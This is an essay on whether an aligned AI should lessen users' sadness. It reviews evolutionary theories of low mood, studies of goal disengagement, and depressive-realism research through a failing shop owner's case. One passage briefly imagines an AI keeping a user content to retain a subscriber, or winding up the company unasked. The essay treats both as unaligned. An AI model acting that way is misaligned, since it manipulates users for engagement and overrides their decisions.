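# Should an aligned AI try to reduce human sadness, and by how much?

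## What sadness is, and what reducing it can mean

Sadness is an unpleasant emotion that people typically feel when they lose something they value or fail at something that matters to them. Many people now tell AI systems about their sadness, and anyone who builds a system to act for its users' good has to decide how it should respond. For example, the owner of a failing shop might tell an AI each night about feeling low. Sales have fallen for a year, and the owner is paying rent from savings and sleeping badly. Some replies would make the owner feel better that night, but it is harder to say whether they would be good replies, because the sadness may be a needless burden or may finally prompt the owner to look at the accounts.

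*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) described a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe psychological distress. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a June 2026 survey in which 36% of US adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, 17% thought the opposite, and a third were unsure.

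### The feelings and how researchers measure them

Negative affect is the general term for any unpleasant feeling or mood. Psychologists usually separate emotions from moods, and *Mood effects on semantic processes* gives the standard distinction. An emotion is short, fairly intense and about something, while a mood is longer, milder and seldom about anything specific. Someone who feels a pang of sadness on opening a letter from the bank is having an emotion, while someone who has felt flat for six weeks, including days off, is in a low mood.

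One family of theories ties each emotion to the state of a person's goals. *On the Function of Boredom* (Bench and Lench, 2013) sets out a version in which sadness goes with a goal that has failed beyond recovery, anger with a failed goal that the person might still regain, and anxiety with an expected threat to a goal. In one evening, the shop owner could be sad about the second branch that will never open, angry at a customer who has not paid, and anxious about next month's wages. Sadness also varies with its cause. *Is Sadness Only One Emotion?* reports an experiment in which participants imagined losing someone or failing to reach a goal. Both made them about equally sad, but failure made them angrier and loss made them more tearful. Some of that anger may be anger at oneself, so the owner probably feels self-reproach as well as sadness on bad evenings.

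Low mood is a lasting state of sadness, pessimism and reduced drive. In *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations*, Turner (2024) lists symptoms that include fatigue, slowed movement, altered appetite, loss of interest and pleasure, self-reproach and poorer thinking. Clinical depression has the same symptoms, and Turner treats the difference as one of degree. A depressed person has many of them at once, for more than two weeks, badly enough to disrupt everyday life. The World Health Organization's overview, *Depression*, uses the same two-week threshold but presents depression as different from regular mood changes. In *Depression in an evolutionary context*, Wolpert (2008) described severe depression as sadness that has become malignant, and held that only the milder states are adaptive. Turner's and Wolpert's views can both be right, because one mechanism could produce both the mild and the severe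 state and be useful only when it produces the mild one. Evidence that mild sadness helps people therefore does not show that depression helps them.

Anxiety is the unpleasant anticipation of something that might go wrong. Grief is the response to a death. It has features of sadness and depression, but *On the nature of grief* argues that it can't be reduced to either, because a grieving person may also be preoccupied with the one who died, watch for signs that they are near, and go over the circumstances of the death. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants, so people can feel lonely in company and not feel lonely when alone. Loneliness may also be hard for others to see. In *The many faces of sorrow* (Tsikandilakis, Bali and colleagues, 2023), volunteers looked at 300 photographs of sad faces. They agreed unanimously on about thirty faces each for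 melancholy, misery, bereavement and despair, but on only seven for loneliness.

Researchers measure all of these mostly by asking people.

| State | Common measure | What respondents do |
|---|---|---|
| Passing feelings and moods | Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS); Profile of Mood States | Rate how well each adjective on a list describes them, now or over a set period |
| Low mood and depression | Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) | Rate how often nine symptoms bothered them in the past two weeks, for a total between 0 and 27; clinicians often take 10 as the point for a closer look |
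| Anxiety | Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) | Rate seven symptoms in the same way, for a total between 0 and 21 |
| Grief | Prolonged Grief scale (PG-13-Revised) | Give the time since the death and rate symptoms such as yearning and disbelief |
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale | Rate how often they lack companionship or feel left out, over 20 items |

A diagnosis of depression, or of prolonged grief disorder (intense, disabling grief that lasts beyond a set period), also takes a clinician's judgement. The questionnaires can track how bad someone feels, but they contain almost nothing about whether the circumstances warrant it. A PHQ-9 total of 12 could come from a shop owner who is right that the business is finished or from one who has misread the accounts. Some of the best-known questionnaires are also imprecise about which feeling they measure. The word "sad" is not among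 the 20 adjectives of the standard PANAS, and only an expanded version has a sadness scale. *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion* traces such problems to the tools' early spread in sport psychology, where practitioners adopted them because they were practical, before researchers agreed on what a mood was.

Bodily measures don't solve the problem. Tsikandilakis and colleagues cite work that says sadness lowers physical arousal, but also many studies in which sad faces or failure raised heart rate and skin conductance.

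### Four ways to reduce a bad feeling

Suppose the owner's questionnaire score falls by half over a month. An AI could have produced that fall by removing the cause of the feeling, correcting a mistaken belief behind it, helping the owner regulate it, or blunting it. The score would be the same in each case.

This division overlaps with a well-known model by the psychologist James Gross, which sorts strategies by when they act. *Sadness regulation strategies and measurement* (Zaid, Hutagalung and colleagues, 2021) summarises the model. Before an emotion reaches full force, people can choose or change their situation, turn their attention elsewhere, or think about the situation differently. Once it has arrived, they can still adjust their response by breathing slowly or hiding what they feel. For an AI, timing matters less than whether the facts change and whether the person ends up understanding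 them.

Removing the cause means changing the circumstances behind the sadness. Chatbots could once do little more than advise, but AI agents can now act through software on a user's behalf. With the owner's permission, an agent could chase the unpaid invoices, look for a cheaper supplier, write to the landlord about the rent, or assemble the papers for winding the company up. Some people already use AI for both emotional and financial matters. In a May 2026 survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 41% of those who use AI for social or emotional purposes had also used it to explore major financial questions. If the shop cannot recover, much of the distress may come from the daily effort of keeping it open, and an orderly closure could remove that cause and relieve the owner more than another loan would. Some causes, such as a death, are beyond any agent's power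 to change.

Sometimes the distress comes from a mistaken belief. The owner may think the family will lose its home if the shop closes, when the debts belong to a limited company and the owner has signed no personal guarantee. Explaining this would both inform and relieve the owner. But correcting a mistake can also make someone feel worse, as it will for an owner who expects Christmas trade to save the shop despite all the figures. A system that corrects only the gloomy mistakes is managing the owner's mood rather than keeping them informed.

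Regulation changes how the owner deals with the feeling and leaves the facts unchanged. Zaid and colleagues found 110 strategies in 40 studies, including reappraisal, distraction, acceptance, problem-solving and turning to other people. An AI might suggest that the owner call a sister, stop reading bank statements in bed, or see the failure as a judgment on the location rather than on their life. The aim is a feeling that the owner can bear and still think about. The most common strategy, found in 18 of the 40 studies, was suppressing the outward signs of emotion. Zaid and colleagues class it as a poor strategy because it tends to reduce positive feelings instead of negative ones. An AI that judges mood from the owner's messages could also easily mistake suppression for recovery.

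Blunting weakens a feeling without changing the circumstances that caused it or improving the person's understanding or ability to cope, as correction and regulation can. Alcohol is a familiar example, and Zaid and colleagues list dependence on alcohol, illicit drugs and medication among the maladaptive strategies. An AI could blunt the owner's low mood with flattery, or with warm reassurance that has no bearing on the accounts. This is not always wrong, since one calm night may leave the owner fit to face the bank in the morning, just as a painkiller lets someone with a broken leg sleep. The difference between blunting and regulation also depends on how often a strategy is used. A distracting conversation on one bad evening is ordinary coping, but having the same conversation every evening for a year as the rent falls due is in effect blunting.

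### What "aligned" settles and what it leaves open

An aligned AI, as the term is used here, acts for people's good as they would endorse it, which may differ from what they want at the moment. The owner may want only comfort tonight, but in a year, knowing how things turned out, may wish the system had brought up the lease. By this definition, a system is not aligned if it keeps the owner content in order to keep a subscriber, or if it winds up the company unasked because it has concluded that closure is for the best.

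The definition doesn't specify what the owner's good consists of. If wellbeing is only how life feels, the owner's sadness reduces it every night. On other theories of wellbeing, the sadness may reduce it less, or some of the sadness may even belong in a good life. Two owners in the same position could reflect carefully and endorse different answers.

Arguments about sadness also tend to confuse its usefulness with its value in itself. The owner's low mood is useful if it leads them to leave the business sooner and lose less money. It stops being useful in this way once something else works just as well, such as a monthly forecast that the owner actually reads. A person might hold that sadness is also valuable as a fitting emotion, even if it changes nothing, because it correctly represents the worth of a shop built over twenty years. Something can also be useful without being valuable in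 itself, as when a toothache sends someone to the dentist. Experiments can show what sadness does, but not whether it is good or bad apart from its effects.

### Why an evolved function is not yet a benefit

Many arguments for leaving bad feelings alone begin with evolution. Turner defines the proper function of a psychological system as whatever the system did that led natural selection to favour it, and there are several competing theories of what that function is for low mood. Even if one of them is correct, it does not follow that a person who feels low tonight gains anything from it.

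The first difficulty is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it makes those who have it better off. Nesse (2005), a psychiatrist who helped to found evolutionary medicine, wrote in *Natural Selection and the Elusiveness of Happiness*, "Happiness and unhappiness are not ends; they are means." When Nesse and Ellsworth (2009), in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders*, describe negative emotions as useful in situations that decrease fitness, they mean useful for survival and reproduction. Buss (2000), in *The Evolution of Happiness*, counts among the obstacles to happiness both evolved mechanisms that produce distress and competitive ones that serve one person at another's expense. The owner's shame at falling behind a rival may be of this kind. It could have spread because it drove some ancestors to win back rank and mates, even if it made most of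 the people who felt it miserable.

*Great minds think different* describes evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that was adaptive in ancestral conditions no longer promotes survival or wellbeing. In a small foraging group, losing livelihood or standing could have threatened a person's life. The shop owner can fall back on insolvency law and other employers, so an emotional response suited to the older stakes may be far too strong. Mismatch can also make a response too weak. A modern debt can compound for years without any cue that would have alarmed an ancestor, so an owner may feel too little about it for too long.

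Natural selection would keep a capacity for low mood that helped on average, even if many episodes did nothing for the person. Turner describes systems such as fear and low mood as useful only in certain circumstances, and allows that they can misfire. The shop owner might be low because the shop is hopeless, or because of an underactive thyroid and a month of broken sleep.

Being natural doesn't make sadness good, since smallpox and death in childbirth are natural too. But *The wisdom of nature* (2008), an essay on human enhancement, finds some truth in the attitude that nature knows best, and offers criteria for the special cases in which people have reason to think they can improve on it. The attitude is right to urge caution, because selection has had a very long time to adjust the parts of the mind to one another, and anyone who wants to remove one should first find out what it does.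 Nesse drew a similar lesson about mood. *Natural selection and the elusiveness of happiness* (2004), an earlier version of the essay on happiness, called for research on the origins of emotions to help people make sensible decisions about new mood-manipulating technologies. An AI that talks to a sad person every night fits that description. In the shop owner's case, the claim that most needs checking is that low mood stops people from putting effort into goals they cannot reach.

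## How low mood limits wasted effort

The best-known evolutionary account of low mood holds that it evolved to stop people from wasting effort. If that is right, an AI that lifts a shop owner's mood every night could help keep them in a failing business. The account makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first, that people in a low mood try less, is nearly true by definition, since reduced drive is part of low mood. The evidence is much weaker for the second claim, that they give up the right things.

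### Nesse's proposal and Turner's defence

*Is depression an adaptation?* (Nesse, 2000) proposes that pessimism and lack of drive could help in "unpropitious" situations, where effort towards a major goal will probably end in danger, loss, injury or waste. They could hold a person back from challenging a dominant rival without hope of winning, or from acting without a workable plan. They could also keep a person from disrupting an unsatisfactory major undertaking when it might still recover or when the alternative is probably worse. So low mood might stop a shop owner from borrowing to expand, but it might also stop them from closing the shop. Because the theory allows for both outcomes, testing it requires more than checking whether people with low mood do less.

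Turner states the idea in terms of net gains, meaning gains worth more than the energy, food or goodwill a person spends to get them. In an example borrowed from Nesse, a herd of mastodon crosses the territory of an early human. A healthy hunter with loyal companions should hunt, but one who is ill or has quarrelled with the group is less likely to succeed, would use up more in trying, and would do better to save their strength. On this view, low mood tracks the overall chance of a net gain and reduces motivation when that chance is lower than normal.

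Nesse also modelled the idea with three strategies for investing resources. One always invested a set amount, another always invested 10% of what it had, and the third, which Nesse called moody, invested less after failures and more after successes. The moody strategy did best as long as failures tended to follow failures and successes to follow successes. For the shop, a year of falling sales probably helps predict next month's sales, but three rainy Saturdays in a row barely do, and an owner who cut back after them would lose trade needlessly.

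Turner defends the theory by asking what reliably triggers low mood, how it reliably changes behaviour, and how those changes could have raised fitness. Severe life events precede more than 80% of cases of depression, and these events range from job loss to bereavement, separation and illness. Failing at purely personal goals also lowers mood, as does making slower progress than expected. Whatever the cause, people in a low mood tend to socialise, work, look after their children and wash less.

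Two rival theories explain some of the causes and effects of low mood. According to the social risk theory, low mood makes people cautious around others when they have become more of a burden than a help to their group. This fits job loss and social withdrawal, but Turner points out that someone can feel low after failing at a painting nobody else will see, and that giving up solitary walks does not reduce social risk. According to the disease theory, low mood keeps people from catching or spreading infections and makes them rest when ill. But the poor hygiene that comes with low mood makes infection more likely, and humans already have disgust to keep them away from germs. Turner concludes that only the theory that low mood saves resources in general fits all the causes and effects.

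The argument is a good one against the two rivals, but the theory is broad enough to fit so many facts that it is hard to refute. The psychologist Daniel Nettle objected that starving animals are in dire circumstances, yet they become more active and take more risks, such as leaving cover when predators are near. Turner replies that hunger overrides low mood in such cases. That may be right, but then almost any burst of activity in an animal or person with low mood could be explained by some other motive.

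Saving effort in general is also different from dropping one hopeless goal. By Turner's own account, an owner in a low mood will put less into the shop, but also less into job applications, friendships and the children. That makes sense in a lean season when waiting does little harm, but less sense for someone who has rent due every month and needs to drop one thing to start another.

### Low mood as a demand for help

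In a different account, the benefit of depression comes from other people. Hagen and Syme, in *Credible sadness, coercive sadness*, observe that tears and sad faces bring help from people who already wish the sad person well, but may not persuade someone whose interests conflict with that person's. They give the example of a widow who wants her sister to help with childcare. Only the widow knows whether she needs the help or could pay for it. If the sisters have a history of conflict, her sister may not believe her.

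A signal could persuade the sister if sending it would be worthwhile only for a person in real need. Hagen and Syme compare depression to a strike. Poorly paid workers lose much less than well-paid workers by giving up a month's wages, so a long strike is good evidence that the pay is bad. A strike also hurts the employer, who then has a reason to settle. Similarly, someone who stops functioning shows that their present situation is worth little to them, and deprives the people around them of work and care that they depend on. Suppose the shop owner's spouse is a partner in the business and, despite months of argument, refuses to close it. The spouse may give way once the owner can no longer get up to open the shop.

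Hagen and Syme gather much evidence that depression is associated with conflict. One study they cite followed 1,869 English couples for two years and found that marital discord predicted later depression, and vice versa. They also cite a finding that depressed American workers lost 5.6 productive hours a week, compared with 1.5 for workers in general. We would expect such losses if depression worked like a strike, but any condition that drains people's energy would also produce them. Hagen and Syme acknowledge that depression often drives others away, and several evolutionary researchers, including Nesse, have criticised their account.

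Hagen and Syme apply the bargaining account only to cases where a person needs help and is in serious conflict with those who could give it. For low mood more broadly, they favour the view that it works like physical pain, by drawing attention to a harm and to ways of limiting it. The best test they report used records on 304,111 Finns to compare four models of how depression rises and falls around a divorce. In the best-fitting model, the risk of divorce sets off depression, which then lowers that risk. However, the researchers used antidepressant use as a stand-in for depression, and a good fit to its timing does not show that depression saved any marriages. Hagen and Syme extend the bargaining account to suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but a person who has such thoughts needs help at once, whatever the evolutionary history of those thoughts.

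The bargaining account gives an AI a different reason for caution from Nesse's. An owner who confides only in a chatbot, and feels well enough afterwards to keep going, may never show the spouse how bad things are. The spouse needs to know, but the owner doesn't have to be depressed to tell them. An AI that helped the owner do so could spare both months of misery.

### Mood as a running average of surprises

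If low mood is to limit wasted effort, it has to depend in some way on how effort has been paying off. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that it depends on how recent outcomes compare with expectations. A simple version of their idea needs only two quantities. Let δ be the surprise in the latest outcome, which is the outcome minus what the person expected, and let h be the person's mood, with zero as neutral. After each outcome,

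h becomes h + η(δ − h)

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one outcome moves the mood. *Navigating Uncertainty* gives the same rule, which it credits to Eldar and Niv, with a further step that keeps mood between −1 and 1. Because each update shrinks the weight of everything that came before, h is a running average in which recent surprises count most. *The pursuit of happiness* describes such an average as a sign of whether an environment is improving or worsening.

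Suppose η is 0.2, the owner starts in a neutral mood, and sales in each of three months are one unit worse than the owner expected. Suppose also that an outside source of comfort, such as a nightly conversation with a warm, admiring chatbot, counts toward the same average and is one unit better than expected each month.

| Month | Surprise in sales | Mood without comfort | Surprise in sales plus comfort | Mood with comfort |
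|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 + 0.2(−1 − 0) = −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.20 + 0.2(−1 + 0.20) = −0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.36 + 0.2(−1 + 0.36) = −0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The sales are the same in both cases. The owner's mood falls month by month towards −1 without comfort, but stays at zero with it, however long the disappointments last. The comforted owner's mood therefore no longer carries information about the shop.

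The rule doesn't make anyone work less unless we add a link between mood and effort, something like Nesse's moody strategy. For instance, if the owner's hours rose and fell in proportion to 1 + h, a 60-hour week would shrink to about 31 hours by the third month without comfort, and would stay at 60 with it. Whether the shorter week helps or hurts the owner depends on whether the shop can recover, which cannot be determined from h.

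Mood may also change how people learn. *Navigating Uncertainty* describes a model in which a person perceives each reward as the real reward multiplied by γ to the power of their mood. If γ is 2 and mood is −0.49, a shop owner perceives a £100 sale as worth about £71, and their expectations fall faster than the sales alone would justify. Eldar and colleagues think this bias can make learning more efficient because outcomes are often connected. If shoppers are deserting the whole street, an owner who becomes gloomy about everything after poor coat sales will learn that hats will sell badly too sooner than one who waits for the hat sales to fall. The bias could also reinforce itself, since a low mood makes the next outcome look worse, and Eldar and colleagues suggest that faults in the mechanism might contribute to mood disorders.

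In this model, mood depends on surprises, not on how good or bad things are. Once the owner has learned to expect poor sales, δ returns to zero and mood recovers by a fifth each month, from −0.49 to −0.39 and then −0.31, even though the shop is doing as badly as ever. Comfort works the same way. If a chatbot is kind every night, the owner soon comes to expect kindness, and the chatbot would then have to keep exceeding that expectation to have the same effect.

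The model does well in the laboratory. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, researchers asked people how happy they felt as they played gambling games, and fitted a fuller version of the model that also included recent rewards and expected winnings. It explained on average 67% of the variation in happiness in a laboratory group, 69% and 64% in two online groups, and 47% in a clinical group. Surprises had more influence than expected winnings. But these were small changes in mood during a game, so they are weak evidence about a low mood that lasts for months and concerns a person's livelihood.

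### Does low mood help people let go?

Psychologists use "goal disengagement" to mean giving up both effort on a goal and commitment to it, and "goal reengagement" to mean taking up a new goal afterwards. People can give up the effort but keep the commitment. Kappes and Schattke (2022), in *You have to let go sometimes*, review work on these "frozen" goals. An owner who has shut the shop but thinks about it all day has a frozen goal. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety.

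Kappes and Schattke also describe an early theory by the psychologist Eric Klinger, in which disengagement has four phases. People who meet an obstacle first try harder, and the goal looks more attractive. If that fails, they become angry, and if the goal still seems out of reach, they become sad and resigned. Then they recover and commit to something new. If Klinger was right, people who are low after a failure should find it easier to give up the goal than people who are not.

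*Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful* (Wrosch and Miller, 2009) tested this with girls aged 15 to 19 in Vancouver. The study enrolled 122 girls, nearly all at high risk of depression but none with a history of psychiatric disorder, and analysed data from 97. The girls answered questionnaires at the start and after about 7, 13 and 19 months. On one of these, the Goal Adjustment Scale, people report how they usually react when they have to stop pursuing an important goal. Four items are about disengagement, such as how easily they reduce their effort, and six are about reengagement.

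Girls with more depressive symptoms at the start became better at disengaging over the following year, while those with few symptoms hardly changed. Initial symptoms explained 21% of the differences in how much the girls changed. The girls whose disengagement improved most had fewer symptoms at 19 months, even after Wrosch and Miller allowed for earlier symptoms. However, the improvement explained only a further 3% of the variation in symptoms at 19 months. Initial symptoms did not predict any change in reengagement.

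This is the best single piece of evidence that low mood helps people learn to let go of goals, partly because the symptoms came first. But the main effect was only barely statistically significant. The girls also described a general tendency, so nobody knows which goals they dropped or whether those goals were out of reach. Wrosch and Miller warn that there may be a point beyond which severe symptoms would make people abandon goals they could have reached.

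A later experiment measured what people did instead of asking them. Forty inpatients with depression and 38 people without it worked on anagrams, some of which had no solution. The inpatients spent less time than the other group on the impossible anagrams but about as long solving the rest. If they had just been slow, they would have taken longer on both. But patients who gave up early on anything difficult could produce the same pattern, because people often solve a solvable anagram before they lose patience. Someone who gives up on an anagram also loses nothing, whereas the owner would lose twenty years of work.

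Dickson, Moberly and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression*, compared 42 depressed adults at two clinics in north-west England with 51 people who had never been depressed. They expected the depressed group to have more trouble letting go of goals, since some theories hold that people become depressed because they cling to goals they cannot reach. Instead, the depressed group reported letting go more easily, averaging 11.1 on the disengagement items (range 4 to 20), compared with 8.9 for the others. They also reported more difficulty taking up new goals, averaging 17.4 on the reengagement items (range 6 to 30), compared with 21.6. Both differences are large, at 0.83 and 1.06 standard deviations.

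The depressed group also listed fewer things they hoped to achieve in 90 seconds (5.2 against 7.2) and thought their hopes less likely to come true. All this looks more like a general retreat from goals than a careful choice of which ones to drop. Dickson and colleagues note a parallel with earlier research linking easier disengagement from goals to suicidal thinking, which is a reason not to treat letting go as a benefit in itself.

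These comparisons also have a weakness that Hagen and Syme point out in depression research generally. Most depressed people have recently suffered adversity and most controls have not, so a difference between the groups may come from the adversity rather than the mood. People whose plans have just collapsed may find it easier to drop a goal because they have good evidence that it is hopeless.

Longitudinal studies can partly avoid this problem, and the two done after Wrosch and Miller's did not confirm their result. In *Well-Being as a Resource for Goal Reengagement*, Haase, Singer and colleagues (2021), including Wrosch, followed 124 Canadian students for 13 months and 257 German graduates from four to twelve months after they left university. Negative affect did not predict changes in disengagement among the students, nor did depressive symptoms among the graduates. In both groups the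 estimates were slightly in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. People who started with more positive affect, satisfaction with life or sense of purpose became better at taking up new goals, though the effects were modest.

Haase and colleagues suggest that depressive symptoms may matter more in adolescence, or may need to be strong but not chronic before they help anyone let go. If low mood has this effect only at some ages and strengths, an AI could not assume that it is helping a given user let go.

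### The combined evidence

*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combines the largest body of evidence, 1,421 results from 235 studies of how people change their goals or give them up. It covers disengagement, reengagement and flexibility, which is a general readiness to change one's goals or methods to suit the circumstances. The table gives the average correlations of all three with feelings. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and Riddell and colleagues count anything above about 0.29 as large.

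| | Disengagement | Reengagement | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant affect | −0.10 (−0.29 to 0.09), 17 results | −0.11 (−0.32 to 0.09), 12 results | −0.39 (−0.73 to −0.08), 3 results |
| Pleasant affect | 0.00 (−0.36 to 0.36), 14 results | 0.35 (0.17 to 0.56), 14 results | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.79), 8 results |

*Average correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.*

The first figure is slightly negative and its interval includes zero, so across these studies people who felt worse were no readier to drop a goal. If bad feelings helped people to let go, the figure should be clearly positive. People who felt worse were also less flexible, but that figure comes from just three results covering 443 people, and the relation did not hold when Riddell and colleagues kept only the longitudinal and experimental studies. People who felt better were readier to take up something new,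 and that relation did hold under the same restriction, at 0.25, though only three results were left.

The figures for pleasant affect need some care because much of that category is optimism, which is an expectation as much as a feeling. Cheering up an owner for the evening with a chatbot does not by itself make them an optimist. Riddell and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in the results on pleasant affect and reengagement, so studies with weak results may be missing and the true figure may be below 0.35. They did not find such signs for unpleasant affect and disengagement.

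Riddell and colleagues suggest that bad feelings may still play an indirect part, through what psychologists call an action crisis. Kappes and Schattke describe this as a conflict over whether to continue with a goal or abandon it, which usually develops after repeated setbacks. For example, a shop owner in an action crisis might draft a closing-down notice on Monday and a new window display on Tuesday. Action crises did correlate with disengagement, at 0.36 across seven results. So low mood might make the owner start to weigh up the costs and benefits of the shop, which might then lead them to close it.

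This is plausible, but the correlations limit how much it can explain. If low mood affected disengagement only through action crises, the overall correlation would be roughly the correlation between low mood and action crises multiplied by the correlation between action crises and disengagement. To keep the product below 0.09, the top of the interval in the table, the first correlation could be no more than about 0.26. If it is higher, low mood must also hinder disengagement by some other route. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of studies differ in their methods and samples. People in an action crisis are also already thinking about quitting, so it isn't surprising that they quit more often.

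The data have other limits, some of which weaken the case against the theory. Only about 36% of the studies were longitudinal or experimental, and results varied widely across studies. Most of the research measured disengagement with the Goal Adjustment Scale, which asks people what they usually do. Nesse makes the more specific claim that a person whose goal has become hopeless feels low because of it and then puts less into that goal. A study comparing generally gloomy people with generally cheerful ones could miss this effect. A proper test would follow particular goals over time, independently judge whether each was still within reach, and record people's mood before they decided whether to give up. Until someone does this on a large scale, the theory remains a reasonable account of why low mood exists, but there is little evidence that low mood helps people who have it today give up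 the right goals.

Other things predict giving up a goal better than mood does. In the results that Riddell and colleagues collected, negative feedback about whether a particular goal was suitable went with more disengagement (0.45), while general negative feedback went with less (−0.66). The first figure rests on three results and the second on two, so they are only a hint. Having an alternative also seems to matter. Kappes and Schattke describe an experiment in which most people with nothing else to do kept working at unsolvable anagrams until their time ran out. When they could switch to another task, the optimists among them left the unsolvable ones markedly sooner. An AI that wanted to help the owner stop wasting effort would therefore have more reason to go through the shop's figures with them and look for other work they might like than to leave them feeling low in the hope that this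 would make them stop.

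## Whether sadness improves judgement

Even if low mood does not help people give up the right goals, it might help them see their situation accurately. If so, an AI that cheered up a shop owner every night would also make the owner worse at judging whether the shop can survive. Psychologists have tested this mainly by comparing people with and without depressive symptoms, or by putting volunteers into a mildly sad mood for a short time. A result from one kind of study may not hold for the other, since people who have been low for months are often also tired, withdrawn and short of sleep.

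### The button and the light

Psychologists call the idea that depressed people judge some things more accurately "depressive realism". The idea comes from experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* recounts that they divided student volunteers into depressed and non-depressed groups by self-reported symptoms, and gave each student a button and a light that flashed occasionally. In each round, students chose whether to press the button, then saw whether the light came on. Afterwards they estimated how much control the button gave them over the light.

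The correct answer is the difference between two probabilities:

control = P(light after pressing) − P(light after not pressing)

If the light comes on in 75% of rounds whether or not the student presses, the student has no control over it. The depressed students' estimates were surprisingly accurate in all four experiments. The other students overestimated their control over a light they could not affect when it came on often or when they wanted it to come on. They underestimated their control when they did have it but disliked the outcome. Similarly, a cheerful shop owner might credit a new window display with sales that would have happened anyway.

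Depressed people may do better at this task simply because they press the button less, as *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* argues. Suppose the light comes on in 75% of 40 rounds whatever anyone does. Someone who presses 36 times sees the light follow a press 27 times, and has only four other rounds to compare. Someone who presses 20 times sees the light 15 times with a press and 15 times without, which makes it much easier to tell that the button does nothing. A cheerful person could get the same evidence by pressing less often. An AI could suggest that the owner advertise only every other week and compare the takings.

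The effect is also small. A 2012 meta-analysis combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations in favour of depressive realism. If we picked one person with depressive symptoms and one without at random, the first would be more realistic about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if mood made no difference. Both groups were too positive on average, by 0.14 standard deviations among people with depressive symptoms and 0.29 among the rest. The advantage was 0.03 in studies with an objective standard of accuracy and 0.15 in studies without one, which can hardly establish who was right.

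In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues tried to replicate the 1979 result with 246 online workers and 134 undergraduates. They preregistered the study, recording their plans in advance. Participants played 40 rounds in one of three conditions, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. In two conditions the button did nothing, and the light came on a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. In the third, participants had some control. Those with more depressive symptoms were no more realistic about their control, and in the online group they overestimated it, though anxiety may explain that. Depressive symptoms also didn't predict how far people overestimated their scores on an intelligence test.

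Alloy objected that this was not a direct replication, Jordan News reported. The new team repeated only one of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest findings, and asked participants to estimate probabilities throughout rather than only at the end. It also measured their symptoms before the day of the test, so their mood could have changed by then. Alloy's most serious objection is that the non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control, so there was no common error for the depressed participants to avoid. This weakens the study as a test of the original finding. But if the illusion disappears when the procedure changes a little, we should not assume that cheerful people have it in everyday life. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a forum post that reviews this literature, quotes an earlier review which found that the evidence for depressive realism was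 weaker in more lifelike studies. Alloy also rejects the popular version of the theory, calling it "too broad and general" to say that depressed people perceive the world more accurately.

Studies of clinical patients give even less support to the idea that sadness improves judgement. According to *Depressive realism and clinical depression*, depressed patients were consistently more negative than other people. When they seemed more accurate about having no control, it was largely because they applied the wrong rule of thumb to less accurate information. Similarly, a business owner who believes that nothing they do makes any difference is correct that they can't change the weather, but mistaken in thinking that their prices don't affect sales.

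### Expectations about the future

The owner also has to predict what will happen, and there is somewhat better evidence that depression removes a bias in prediction. In a common experiment, people estimate their chance of some misfortune, learn how common it really is, and estimate again. Healthy people tend to revise their estimates more when the news is better than they expected than when it is worse. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent replication of this work, and it confirmed that people experiencing depression respond about equally to good and bad news. Its results for pleasant events were inconclusive.

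So a depressed owner might take a bad forecast more seriously than a cheerful one would. But someone who treats good and bad news alike can still be wrong if they started out too gloomy. *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating* tested this by asking people how likely others were to choose them as a teammate, then recording how often others did. People with more symptoms specific to depression started with lower expectations, but this was not because others chose them less. Expectations were almost unrelated to how often people were chosen, with a correlation of 0.06 among 66 people, so the cheerful participants had no special insight either.

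### Attention to detail

The Australian psychologist Joseph Forgas makes a different claim, that mild, passing sadness makes people notice and remember details better. *A systematic review of the relationship between emotion and susceptibility to misinformation* (Sharma, Wade and Jobson, 2022) explains the theory behind this: people in a bad mood tend to pay more attention to the particulars of new information than people in a good mood, and relate it less to what they already know, including stereotypes.

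Forgas's team tested the claim in a Sydney newsagent's by putting ten small objects on the counter and questioning shoppers as they left (Medical Xpress, 2009). On cold, rainy days with sombre music playing, shoppers remembered three times as many objects as on bright days, and were less likely to remember objects that had not been there. Forgas said in UNSW's *Bad mood equals better memory* (2009) that a little sadness turned out to be a good thing.

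A follow-up check noted by the British Psychological Society found that shoppers did not stay longer to keep out of the rain, so extra time in the shop is unlikely to explain the difference. But the study grouped shoppers by the weather, and people who go out for a newspaper in a storm may differ from those who go out in sunshine. A threefold difference is also suspiciously large for such a mild change of mood.

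Researchers have done more work on a related finding about witnesses. In three experiments reported in *Mood effects on eyewitness memory* (Forgas, Laham and Vargas, 2005), people witnessed an event and later received misleading details about it. A bad mood made people less likely to absorb the false details into their memories, and a good mood made them more likely to. None of them noticed the effect.

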